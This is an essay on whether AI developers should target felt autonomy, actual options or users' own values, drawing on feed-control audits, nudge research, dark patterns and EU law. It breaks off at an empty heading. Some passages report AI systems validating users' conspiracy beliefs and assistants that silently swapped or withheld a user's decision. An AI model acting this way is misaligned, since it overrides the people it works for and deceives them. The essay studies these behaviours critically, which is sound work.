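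Regret looks like a better guide because it is the person's own judgment, but it can mislead too. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told it things like "it wasn't me". But regret can also come from a bad result. Someone who sends a scripted message to a man she likes may feel that it was inauthentic if he blocks her, but not if he says yes. And the people whose beliefs have gone furthest wrong may have no regrets at all. Most users who had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had validated still believed them.

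### Empowered in a narrow place

A different objection comes from the example of the prisoner. If he can be fully empowered in his cell, a developer could apparently meet the target by helping people make the best of whatever situation they are in, including one the developer created. Suppose a music service doesn't let its customers take their playlists elsewhere, and its assistant tells this to anyone who asks. If a customer who values her playlists understands this, decides to stay and acts on her values, nothing is wrong under the three-part definition.

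Sharma and colleagues accept this feature of their definition. They describe someone who values lasting friendships and works at them, but lives too far from her friends to keep them up. By their definition she isn't situationally disempowered, although the world doesn't fit her values. They can fairly reply that they never offered a complete account of freedom, and wanted something they could detect in a single chat transcript, which contains little about the rest of a person's life. They also treat people's gradual exclusion from the economy and culture as a more permanent and pervasive form of disempowerment, partly because it narrows what people can do to express their values. So the definition may work well for auditing conversations and still be too narrow as the sole target for a company that also decides what its customers can do.

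Ji's argument suggests a further reply, that people need some options to have values of their own. A student with helpful relatives, good teachers and time to change course can treat an assistant's career advice as one opinion among several. A student with few people to ask and no money to start again may rely mainly on that advice when planning her future. Her preferences may also have adapted to what she could get. A developer who cares about people's own values therefore has good reason to protect their chances to experiment and change course, especially when those chances are already few.

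That reply covers people whose values are still forming and many others whose values might change. It applies much less to a prisoner who settled long ago what matters to him. He knows why he is in prison, and an assistant helps him write to his daughter every week in words he stands behind, but he still can't visit her.

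## Does the feeling of control track real control?

The prisoner knows that he can't visit his daughter. People who use a feed or an AI assistant often know much less about what they can do, because they see what the system showed them but not what it would have shown them if they had pressed a different button. If they could still sense roughly how much control they have, the choice between the two targets would matter little, because a developer could aim at felt autonomy and expect actual options to follow.

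Most of the research is about feeling in control of a result. This is only part of what autonomy questionnaires cover, but it is easier to check because researchers can test, for example, whether a button works as labeled.

### A slider that does nothing

Some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts do nothing except give people a sense of control. Researchers call them placebo controls. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested the idea on social media. People browsed a feed with a slider for adjusting it, but in one version the slider only shuffled the posts. People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether or not it worked, and the fake one raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. When the posts didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

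On this evidence, a company that cared only about satisfaction would not need to connect the slider to anything. But an overlapping team, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), later found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They had 762 American adults browse Twitter posts for one minute. Some had a slider with seven positions, each showing a seventh of the posts, sorted by number of likes. Others had an identical-looking slider that showed a random seventh at each position. The remaining groups had either no slider, with posts shuffled or in chronological order, or only a button that swapped the first two threads.

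The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups, about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider. The difference was so small partly because fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

Hsu and colleagues chose the groups so that four possible explanations of a placebo effect would predict different results:

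| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, so they think it has. | People who use either slider feel more in control, and are more satisfied as a result. | Probably right, but the effect is small. |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction. | Any click raises satisfaction, even on the swap button, without raising felt control. | Little sign of it. |
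| Sovereignty: people value being able to change the feed. | Even people who never touch the slider feel more in control and more satisfied. | No sign in the main experiment, unclear in the follow-ups. |
| Randomness: shuffling brings up more varied posts. | A shuffled feed satisfies people more than one in order of time, even with no slider. | Little sign of it. |

Expectations were the best-supported explanation because people who used a slider felt somewhat more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. The support is indirect, though. Hsu and colleagues deliberately didn't ask people what they expected, since asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have been different from the start, although the researchers adjusted for some differences.

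The comparison between the two sliders matters more for a developer choosing a target. Using the fake slider multiplied the odds of feeling in control by about 1.5, and using the working one multiplied them by about 1.3. Both effects were small. Both estimates are also uncertain and their ranges overlap, so we can't conclude that the fake slider felt better, but there is no sign that people felt the difference between a fake slider and a working one. A company that repaired the fake slider would therefore have had no reason to expect its users to report feeling more in control.

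Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments that ruled out several explanations for the earlier study's much larger effect. They pooled participants from these experiments with the few people in the main experiment who had used their own feeds, for a total of 123 Twitter users, and the effect was again small. One explanation they couldn't rule out is that the feed in the 2018 study showed only ten posts at a time. People had to move the slider to see others, whereas people in the later study could scroll. If that is right, the fake slider in 2018 gave people a real option, though its label was misleading, and some of the extra satisfaction wasn't a placebo effect.

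In the follow-ups, people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, yet they weren't more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people understood "I felt in control" in different ways. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. The first meaning is close to having an option, and a developer can't tell which one has gone up from a survey that doesn't distinguish the two.

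### Choosing a lottery ticket

Psychologists have studied illusions of control since at least 1975, when Ellen Langer reported that people were less willing to sell or swap a lottery ticket if they had picked it themselves. Many psychologists concluded that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win, even when every ticket has the same chance.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing caused almost no illusion of control. They point out that Langer's participants may simply have liked the football player or symbol on the ticket they chose, or may have worried about how they would feel if they sold a winner. In their first experiment, people who chose their lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9, compared with 5.45 for people who received random numbers.

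To test whether these measures were too crude to detect a feeling of control, Klusowski and colleagues ran two experiments in which choosing actually helped some participants. In one, people could bet up to $0.50 on a number. For half of them, each of the six numbers had a 35% chance of winning. For the rest, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so anyone who could choose had an obvious advantage. In the other experiment, people saw a picture of six identical-looking chocolates, with or without flavour labels, and predicted how much they would like the one they chose or received.

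| | Chose | Did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average bet, equal chances | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Average bet, unequal chances | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Predicted satisfaction out of 9, no labels | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Predicted satisfaction out of 9, labels | 7.84 | 6.04 |

Choosing made a clear difference only when it gave people real control. This is the best evidence that the feeling of control can track real control. It also supports what Botti and colleagues found about choosing without enough information to tell the options apart.

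Four later experiments did seem to show an illusion. In one, people saw three identical boxes, one of which held a $1 bonus. Those who chose a box put its chance of winning at 35.6% on average, and those who received one at random said 32.1%. But some people seem to have had a favourite box from the start. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will choose it if she can and give it a high chance of winning, but if she is given a box at random, she will usually get a different one.

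Klusowski and colleagues tested this by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. In two experiments, 33% and 26% of these people already thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal. People who had chosen a box didn't give their favourite a higher chance than people who hadn't chosen yet, so choosing had revealed their mistake without causing it.

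These results are reassuring about lotteries and chocolates, but they only partly apply to feeds. In most of the experiments, people knew the odds or could easily work them out, while nobody tells the user of a feed how likely a button is to work. Someone who moves a slider also sees the posts change immediately, which can create what Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) call apparent action causation, the illusion that our own action caused an outcome. The user of the fake popularity slider is partly right, because she did change the feed, though not in the way the label described.

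### Buttons that work better than they feel

People can also make the opposite mistake and feel powerless when a control works. Much of the evidence comes from YouTube, where users can press buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an audit of these controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. As Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains, Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group whose button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. Researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones volunteers had rejected.

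Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports a survey of 2,757 people. Among those who described using YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% had a mixed impression. Mozilla concluded that people are right to feel they have little control.

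YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez objected that Mozilla hadn't considered how the system works, and said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because that could create echo chambers (Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*). If the buttons are meant to affect only one video or channel, Mozilla counted many recommendations as failures that YouTube never meant to prevent. This is a fair criticism of the audit but a weaker defence of the buttons, since a user who presses "Not interested" has no obvious way to know what it covers. Even the channel button wasn't fully reliable, since videos from the rejected channel still made up about 0.1% of later recommendations, down from about 0.4%.

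Mozilla's figures also suggest that "no effect" is too pessimistic. In the group whose presses sent no feedback, about 2.3% of recommendations resembled a rejected video, or 23 in every 1,000. Mozilla used a selected set of videos to calculate what percentage of unwanted recommendations each button prevents. If those percentages apply here too, "Not interested" would leave about 20 unwanted videos per 1,000, and "Don't recommend channel" about 13. Hardly anyone could notice the difference between 23 and 20 over several weeks, so a user who says the "Not interested" button did nothing may be accurately reporting what she could see.

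The survey doesn't show how common this feeling is, because the respondents had all volunteered to install a tool called RegretsReporter and many probably had complaints already. Mozilla also reported what people felt separately from what the buttons did, so we can't tell whether the people who felt the buttons had no effect were right in their own case.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a very different result for the same button. They used software to simulate users who watched 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the homepage, more than any other method, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

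They also surveyed 300 American YouTube users. Of these, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed, so for them it was at most a formal option. Respondents who had used it to remove recommendations rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, lower than the rating for "Don't recommend channel". This ranking is the reverse of the simulation's, but it matches the results of Mozilla's experiment with real users.

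Both rankings could be correct. The simulated users rejected a video from the topic whenever one appeared on the homepage, and had stopped watching the topic. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button only when they felt like it, and may have kept watching similar videos. "Not interested" seems to give a great deal of control to someone who uses it as consistently as the simulated users did, but rather little to most people. By the standard of effective options, which takes account of effort, the users' lower opinion of the button may be fairly accurate.

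More recent work on TikTok supports the same conclusion. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could test different behavior on accounts with the same past. They started with accounts that had watched a lot of cooking videos. When the copies kept watching cooking videos, 30.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking. The share was 16% when the copies skipped cooking videos and 4.75% when they marked each one "Not interested".

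Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which users complained that the button didn't work, though a fall from 61 videos to 10 should be easy to notice. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), some participants also said that platforms didn't respond to it effectively or immediately. One reason may be that people expect the topic to disappear. In a separate part of the TikTok audit, an account that had shown no interest in anything still got 17 cooking videos out of 200. A user who gets 10 sees fewer than that account did, but she may well think the button has failed if she was hoping for none.

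The button is also hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on the video. Its effect may not last. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, then had some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, the topic came back strongly in all five cooking tests, four of the fitness tests and two of the betting tests. This happened less often among accounts that had used "Not interested". A person who is trying to give up betting and watches a few clips could undo some of her effort without realising it.

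### More control over the same videos

The audits measured what the controls did, while *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) measured how people felt when TikTok's design was changed. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 used their own accounts in a laboratory, trying four versions of the feed in varying order. In the normal version, videos play automatically and the feed never ends. The second version paused after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to load more, the third required the user to press play for each video, and the fourth did both. After each session of 4 to 12 minutes, participants guessed how long it had lasted and filled in an 11-item questionnaire on their sense of agency, meaning the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results.

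| Version | Sense of agency | Overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal feed | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Load more | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Press play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Having to press play clearly raised people's sense of agency, whether or not they also had to load more videos. Having only to load more videos made no statistically clear difference. Guesses about time varied too much between people to support a firm conclusion.

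The participants had gained control over when a video started, and they were probably right to feel more control over that. But TikTok still picked the videos, and the new versions gave people no new way to influence its choices. People could already stop watching in the normal version. A developer who saw only the agency scores might wrongly think that users now had more say over which videos they were shown.

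Participants also tended to prefer the load-more version to the press-play version. Some said they opened TikTok to be carried along, and that pressing play every time would spoil it. The study included only 20 young adults and used short sessions, so it can't show what people would want after a month. But it does suggest that users may not prefer the design that makes them feel in control.

### When explanations lower felt autonomy

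Giving people more information sometimes makes them feel less autonomous. In an experiment reported in *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions for an organisation with recommendations from an AI system. Those who got a detailed rationale with each recommendation rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.84 for those who got very little explanation.

The difference is small (d = −0.19). If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with little explanation would report more autonomy about 55% of the time. The effect was larger in men than in women, absent among students aged 23 to 25, and reversed in those who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity. Subgroup results from a single experiment often fail to replicate, so a developer shouldn't rely much on them. In the experiment by Sankaran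 and colleagues, explanations had no clear overall effect on perceived autonomy.

Still, a developer who aimed only at felt autonomy would remove the rationales. That seems a mistake, because a student who can see why the system recommends closing a branch can also see that it used last year's figures. The rationale removes none of her options and may make it easier for her to reject the recommendation.

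Alternatively, the students may have been right to feel less autonomous, because the rationales pushed them towards the system's answer. A long, confident argument can be harder to reject than a bare suggestion, particularly for someone with little experience. We could separate the two readings by including some bad recommendations and counting how often students rejected them. If students with rationales rejected more of these than students without them, the explanations increased their control even though they felt less autonomous.

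### When to trust the feeling

The feeling of control was a good guide to real control when people could see their options and how much choosing would help. People with labelled chocolates knew that choosing was an advantage, while those with unlabelled ones mostly didn't think it was. In the drone experiment, where missing actions were visibly greyed out, people noticed whether they had one action or two. Similarly, a traveller who sorts flights by price and sees the cheapest move to the top can judge that control about as well as an auditor could.

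A quick and visible effect isn't always enough, though. The fake popularity slider changed the feed at once, and every post showed its number of likes, so people could have discovered that the slider was fake. Few had much reason to check in a one-minute session. It seems to matter more whether someone would notice if the control stopped working. The traveller would notice within seconds, because she wants a cheap flight and can read the prices. Someone who presses "See fewer posts like this" would find it much harder to notice, because the label is vague, the effect may take weeks, and she never sees the feed she would have had otherwise.

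Some settings give users no noticeable sign of whether they work. Hsu and colleagues mention a Facebook setting that let people share their data with "Friends Only", though Facebook still passed it to apps that those friends used. The case ended in a $5 billion settlement. People who chose the setting had no reason to feel less in control than if it had worked, so a survey of how they felt would not have revealed the problem.

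A company can test whether a score is useful for judging a particular control. With the consent of a few thousand users, it could switch the control off for a random half of them for a month, without saying which half, and compare the two groups' ratings. If the ratings are the same, they can't show whether the control works, and the company has to measure the control's effect directly, for instance with matched accounts like those in the TikTok audit. Direct measurement takes more work than a survey but much less than working out everything a user could do, because the company only has to establish whether one control works as described.

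## Does steering reduce freedom when every option remains?

A control can work as labeled and still be set up so that few people use it. A video app might play the next video automatically and have a clearly marked setting that turns this off. Every user can stop after one video, but many will probably watch another because it has already started.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called influences like this nudges in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a part of the choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't.

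By a simple count, the diners have lost no options, since the crisps are still on a lower shelf. A diner who takes an apple may feel that she just wanted one. Even if fruit sales double under the new layout, someone counting options and someone measuring felt autonomy could both find no change.

### Control over one's own judgement

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected to nudges of this kind in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They grant that a nudge hardly affects a person's freedom, meaning which alternatives she can choose. But it can reduce her autonomy, by which they mean her control over her own evaluations and deliberation, whatever she feels. If the canteen tells her that apples are healthier, she can decide how much that matters to her. But if it relies on her habit of taking whatever is nearest, her lunch reflects the canteen's tactics as well as her own judgement,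 even if the apple is good for her.

One of Sunstein's replies is that choice architecture is unavoidable. A canteen has to put something at eye level, and an assistant has to list some flight first. That is true, but it doesn't make every order equally respectful. Listing the cheapest flight first because travellers care about price is different from listing the one that pays the highest commission. The reply is also weaker for software, because a canteen has one layout for everybody, while an assistant can learn which order most influences each user. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging".

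Sunstein also argues that nudges can support autonomy, because attention is limited. With a sensible default pension fund, someone who finds pensions dull can spend her evening on a decision she cares about. Hausman and Welch have little objection to nudges that inform people, such as reminders and nutrition labels, so the disagreement is mostly about defaults, ordering and wording.

Sunstein thinks nudges should be open to public scrutiny and make people better off by their own standards. These conditions would rule out the assistant that earns a secret commission. They don't fully answer Hausman and Welch, though, since a diner may be glad to eat more fruit and still not have decided to eat this apple.

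In 2013 the bioethicist Yashar Saghai suggested a more practical test, under which an influence preserves a person's freedom if she can easily resist it. She must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers, and nothing in the situation should make either hard. A pre-ticked box next to the "Buy" button might pass. A ranking in which a company has secretly sold the top place would fail, because the user can't notice the influence. The test concerns what she could notice, so she may be free even when she clicks without thinking. But a developer who applies it has to find out what users can notice instead of assuming it.

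### How strong defaults are, and how they feel

Some defaults have very large effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) reports on an American company that started enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. If half of people would choose an option anyway, an effect this large means about 75% choose it when it is the default. The true average is probably lower, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this across more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges. The average fell from *d* = 0.43 to 0.04, which would raise the share choosing an option from 50% to about 52%,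 and the range of plausible values included zero. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive. Results varied so much that some nudges may work well while many do nothing.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining every trial run by two American teams that test nudges for governments. The nudges in these 126 trials changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for those in academic journals. But hardly any of the trials tested a default, so they provide little evidence about the pension plan. A developer can't assume that a default will be either powerful or harmless.

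Defaults don't seem to make people feel much less free. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) gave people money in a laboratory and let them contribute some of it to climate protection, with a suggested amount already filled in. Some participants were also told that this amount might influence their decision, that its purpose was to raise contributions, or both. The default raised contributions, the disclosures didn't weaken this effect, and participants showed no clear sign of feeling that their freedom was threatened. In online experiments by Jonas Wachner, Marieke Adriaanse and Denise De Ridder (2021), people who made real choices under a default generally didn't report less autonomy than people who chose without one.

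A supporter of felt autonomy can fairly say that a default did no harm if people knew about it and didn't mind. The argument is less convincing for a hidden default, because people can't object to something they haven't noticed.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Dark patterns are interface designs that push people towards choices that benefit the company, often by confusing them or wearing them down. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested some in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value, free at first and then billed monthly. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild design that marked accepting as "recommended" and added an extra step with loaded wording for declining. A third saw an aggressive design, which added more screens, forced waits and a confusingly worded question.

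| Design | Share who signed up |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The aggressive design made people angrier, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash. A company that tracked resentment would therefore learn to drop the aggressive design and keep the mild one, which more than doubled sign-ups. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design. People in all three groups could decline, so counting their options would reveal no problem with either design.

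### When an assistant makes the shortlist

A canteen diner can still look at the lower shelf, but someone who asks an AI assistant what to buy usually sees only the few products it names. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls these products a generated set and notes that both the products and their order can change when someone repeats the same question. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that interactive shopping agents reduce the number of alternatives people consider, and that people focus on items near the top of a list.

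A longer shortlist may help. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that offering several recommendations instead of one can reduce bias, because users can pick whichever best fits their preferences. But the benefit would be smaller if the suggestions were similar. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) had AI agents choose from lists of 150 items, in some cases after reading a summary of the person they were choosing for, and concludes that such agents make people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. More people end up with the same few items, even though all 150 remain available.

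Agents that act for a user can also narrow her options before she sees any. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most models contacted only a small share of the available businesses, even when a search returned many more, and tended to accept early proposals. Consumers did worse when the agent got more search results. The drop was smallest with GPT-4o, where consumers did 4.3% worse with 100 results than with three.

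Sellers can nudge the agent too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave six models a choice of three products. A nudge in a product's favour raised the chance of choosing it by 25 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.5 for GPT-5, but the effect wasn't statistically clear for two other models. Ratings affected every model's choices much more than nudges did. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are out of date, but such nudges pose a new problem for Saghai's test because the user can't notice or resist a nudge aimed at her agent.

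### A letter that made a different decision

An assistant can also change a choice after the user has made it. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent*, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They first worked with an assistant on a letter supporting the company. After another investor pulled out, all 360 chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant's script differed between groups.

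For one group it wrote the cancellation letter, and 88.3% sent it. For a second group it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it didn't point out the change. The full text was on the screen, and participants could approve it, ask for changes or hold it back. Of the 60 people in the second group, 45 sent the suspension letter and only seven sent a real cancellation.

Participants felt more pushed by the assistants that were open with them than by the one that replaced their decision, which is the most worrying result for anyone who aims at felt autonomy. On a seven-point scale, people whose letter had been switched rated the assistant 2.37 for trying to change their mind, about the same as people who got the letter they asked for (2.57). Assistants that openly questioned the decision, or asked permission to give their view, scored between 3.90 and 4.60, even though every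 letter sent in those groups carried out the cancellation.

The switch may have misled fewer than 45 people. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted suspension, and only 11 still wanted to cancel. Even in the group that got the right letter, 43% later preferred suspension. Because the question came after the letter was sent, we can't tell who had changed their mind and who had missed the switch.

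Real models sometimes do the same thing. The researcher had six models help a simulated founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to stay private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 replaced the decision with something like a pause or a delay.

In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) suggest asking who can start, veto or override each decision, separately from how a system presents the choices. The people with the switched letter had a veto, but most didn't use it, and some probably saw no reason to.

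### Measuring effective options

Someone who favours actual options can reply that we should count only effective options, which a person knows about and can take without unreasonable difficulty. Cancelling is then less of an option when it takes nine screens than when it takes two.

A developer could measure this by asking a sample of users which options they think they have, then asking them to reach a particular one. The developer would record how many steps they take, how long they take, and how many give up. Paying those who succeed helps to separate people who can't find the option from people who don't care about it.

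Suppose an assistant shows three of 40 flights, with a link to the rest. If 60% of users understand what the link does, and 80% of those can reach any given flight within a minute, the other 37 flights are effective options for 48% of users. The average user then has 3 + 0.48 × 37, or about 21, effective options. If a redesign makes the link small and grey, and only 20% of users understand it, the average falls to about 9, though the simple count is still 40. The one-minute limit is a judgement, so it would be better to report results for several limits.

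When an AI generates the set of options, the developer can repeat the same request many times to estimate how often each option appears. A hotel that appears in 5% of replies has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once if a user asks three times, assuming the replies are independent. To check whether people notice steering, the developer could reuse a question from a 2026 study. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* asked people who had chosen an ebook whether the recommendations seemed biased, and towards which books.

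This is a good answer to hidden links and long cancellation processes. It doesn't cover the pension plan if every employee knows about the default and can opt out with one short form. An employee's effective options are then the same as before, although the default may well determine what she does. Those who favor the options target can accept this and say that her freedom is intact. Hausman and Welch's complaint about how she came to choose remains, and it belongs to the third target, a person's own values.

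### What EU law protects

European law addresses these issues through separate laws. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, the AI Act covers AI systems, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover businesses that sell to consumers.

| Rule | What it requires | What it guards |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Platforms may not deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, or otherwise seriously impair free and informed decisions. | A process |
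| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations and, if they offer several versions, let users switch easily. | A process, and access to existing options |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. | An option |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody may use AI to distort behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities, where significant harm is likely. | A process |
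| Digital Fairness Act (proposed), Article 10 | Traders may not deceive or manipulate consumers through online interfaces. | A process |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed), Article 17 | Companies must provide an off switch for addictive features. | An option |

None of these rules protects the feeling of freedom, so a company can't defend a manipulative design by showing that its users felt free. This seems right given how people reacted to the mild dark patterns.

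A case involving Article 38 shows why it matters whether an option is effective. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the apps returned users to the profiled feed after they left the other one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to preserve users' choice.

The harm condition limits the AI Act's ban, which would probably not cover an assistant that steers a traveller to a slightly worse flight. Article 25 covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already covers. Article 10 of the new proposal would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

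The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026, but Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. Its first stated aim is to reduce the harm that consumers suffer from problematic digital practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and a separate one on children's safety are the first to put the term "addictive design" into the operative part of an EU legislative text. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A company could then be found to have unlawfully distorted a viewer's decision to watch one more video, even though the viewer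 bought nothing.

Ten dark patterns would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Autoplay and endless scrolling would be treated more mildly. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She works for a digital rights group and thinks this leaves too much to users. Of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. An off switch will do little for users who never find it, though the evidence on defaults doesn't show how much difference having these features off by default would make.

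The proposal also covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. According to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade press article by Dolejš, a user would have to choose when she first uses an agent whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. She could change her choice at any time. Before asking for her approval, an agent would have to give her basic information such as the price and the seller's name.

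This protects a process by settling who has the final say, and it sensibly avoids a default. But confirming each contract protects the user only against problems she can see on the screen. The electricity customer still wouldn't learn about the seven tariffs her assistant left out, and most of the people with the switched letter sent it with the whole text in front of them.

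## What satisfaction shows when preferences adapt to what is offered

Defaults and rankings affect what a person picks today. If a system steers her for months, it may also change what she likes, and she may end up satisfied with things she wouldn't have wanted before. Her survey scores would then rise, just as they would if the system had become better at finding what she already wanted.

### The fox and the grapes

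In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and says they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they change to fit what is available. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the change as a reaction to discomfort. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, so the fox stops wanting it without deciding to.

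Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* uses the fox against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is denied grapes he doesn't want. But he stopped wanting them only because he expected not to get them, so his preferences can hardly justify the arrangement. Elster's more practical objection is that if people adapt completely to whatever they get, every policy will satisfy them, and satisfaction gives no reason to choose one policy over another. A developer comparing two feeds has the same difficulty if users would come to like either.

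Elster did not object to people deliberately changing their desires to suit their circumstances, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He called this character planning. A man who can't afford to travel might teach himself to enjoy walking near his home, knowing what he was doing and why. The fox's desires change without his being aware of it. Elster also thought that people in the fox's position tend to belittle what they can't have, while character planners learn to value what they can.

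The line between the two is hard to draw. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that an unconscious origin can't be the whole problem, because hardly anyone consciously decides to want food or sleep. A person's approval of her desire also isn't enough to make it autonomous. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Suppressing her reluctance would satisfy that wish without making her more autonomous.

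Colburn considers a preference suspect if the person who holds it is necessarily unaware of what explains it. The fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were too high. A hungry person, however, can learn why she is hungry and still want food. This suggests a rough test of whether a feed could have changed a user's tastes in the same way if she had known what it was doing.

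### Women who didn't complain

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum applied the idea to women she had met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her, and seems to have thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest because she saw no prospect of change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished.

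After the programme, the women in Andhra Pradesh were much more discontented, and they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A survey of their satisfaction with the village might well have made the programme look like a failure. Yet they were happy with the changes it had brought and wouldn't have gone back.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum concludes that some preferences are "bad bases for social policy". She rejects the view that all existing preferences should count equally, because it would leave Jayamma with her unfair wages. She also rejects the opposite view, that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them, because it ignores what they have learned from experience. She instead proposes a list of central capabilities, which people remain free not to use.

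### When adapting is reasonable

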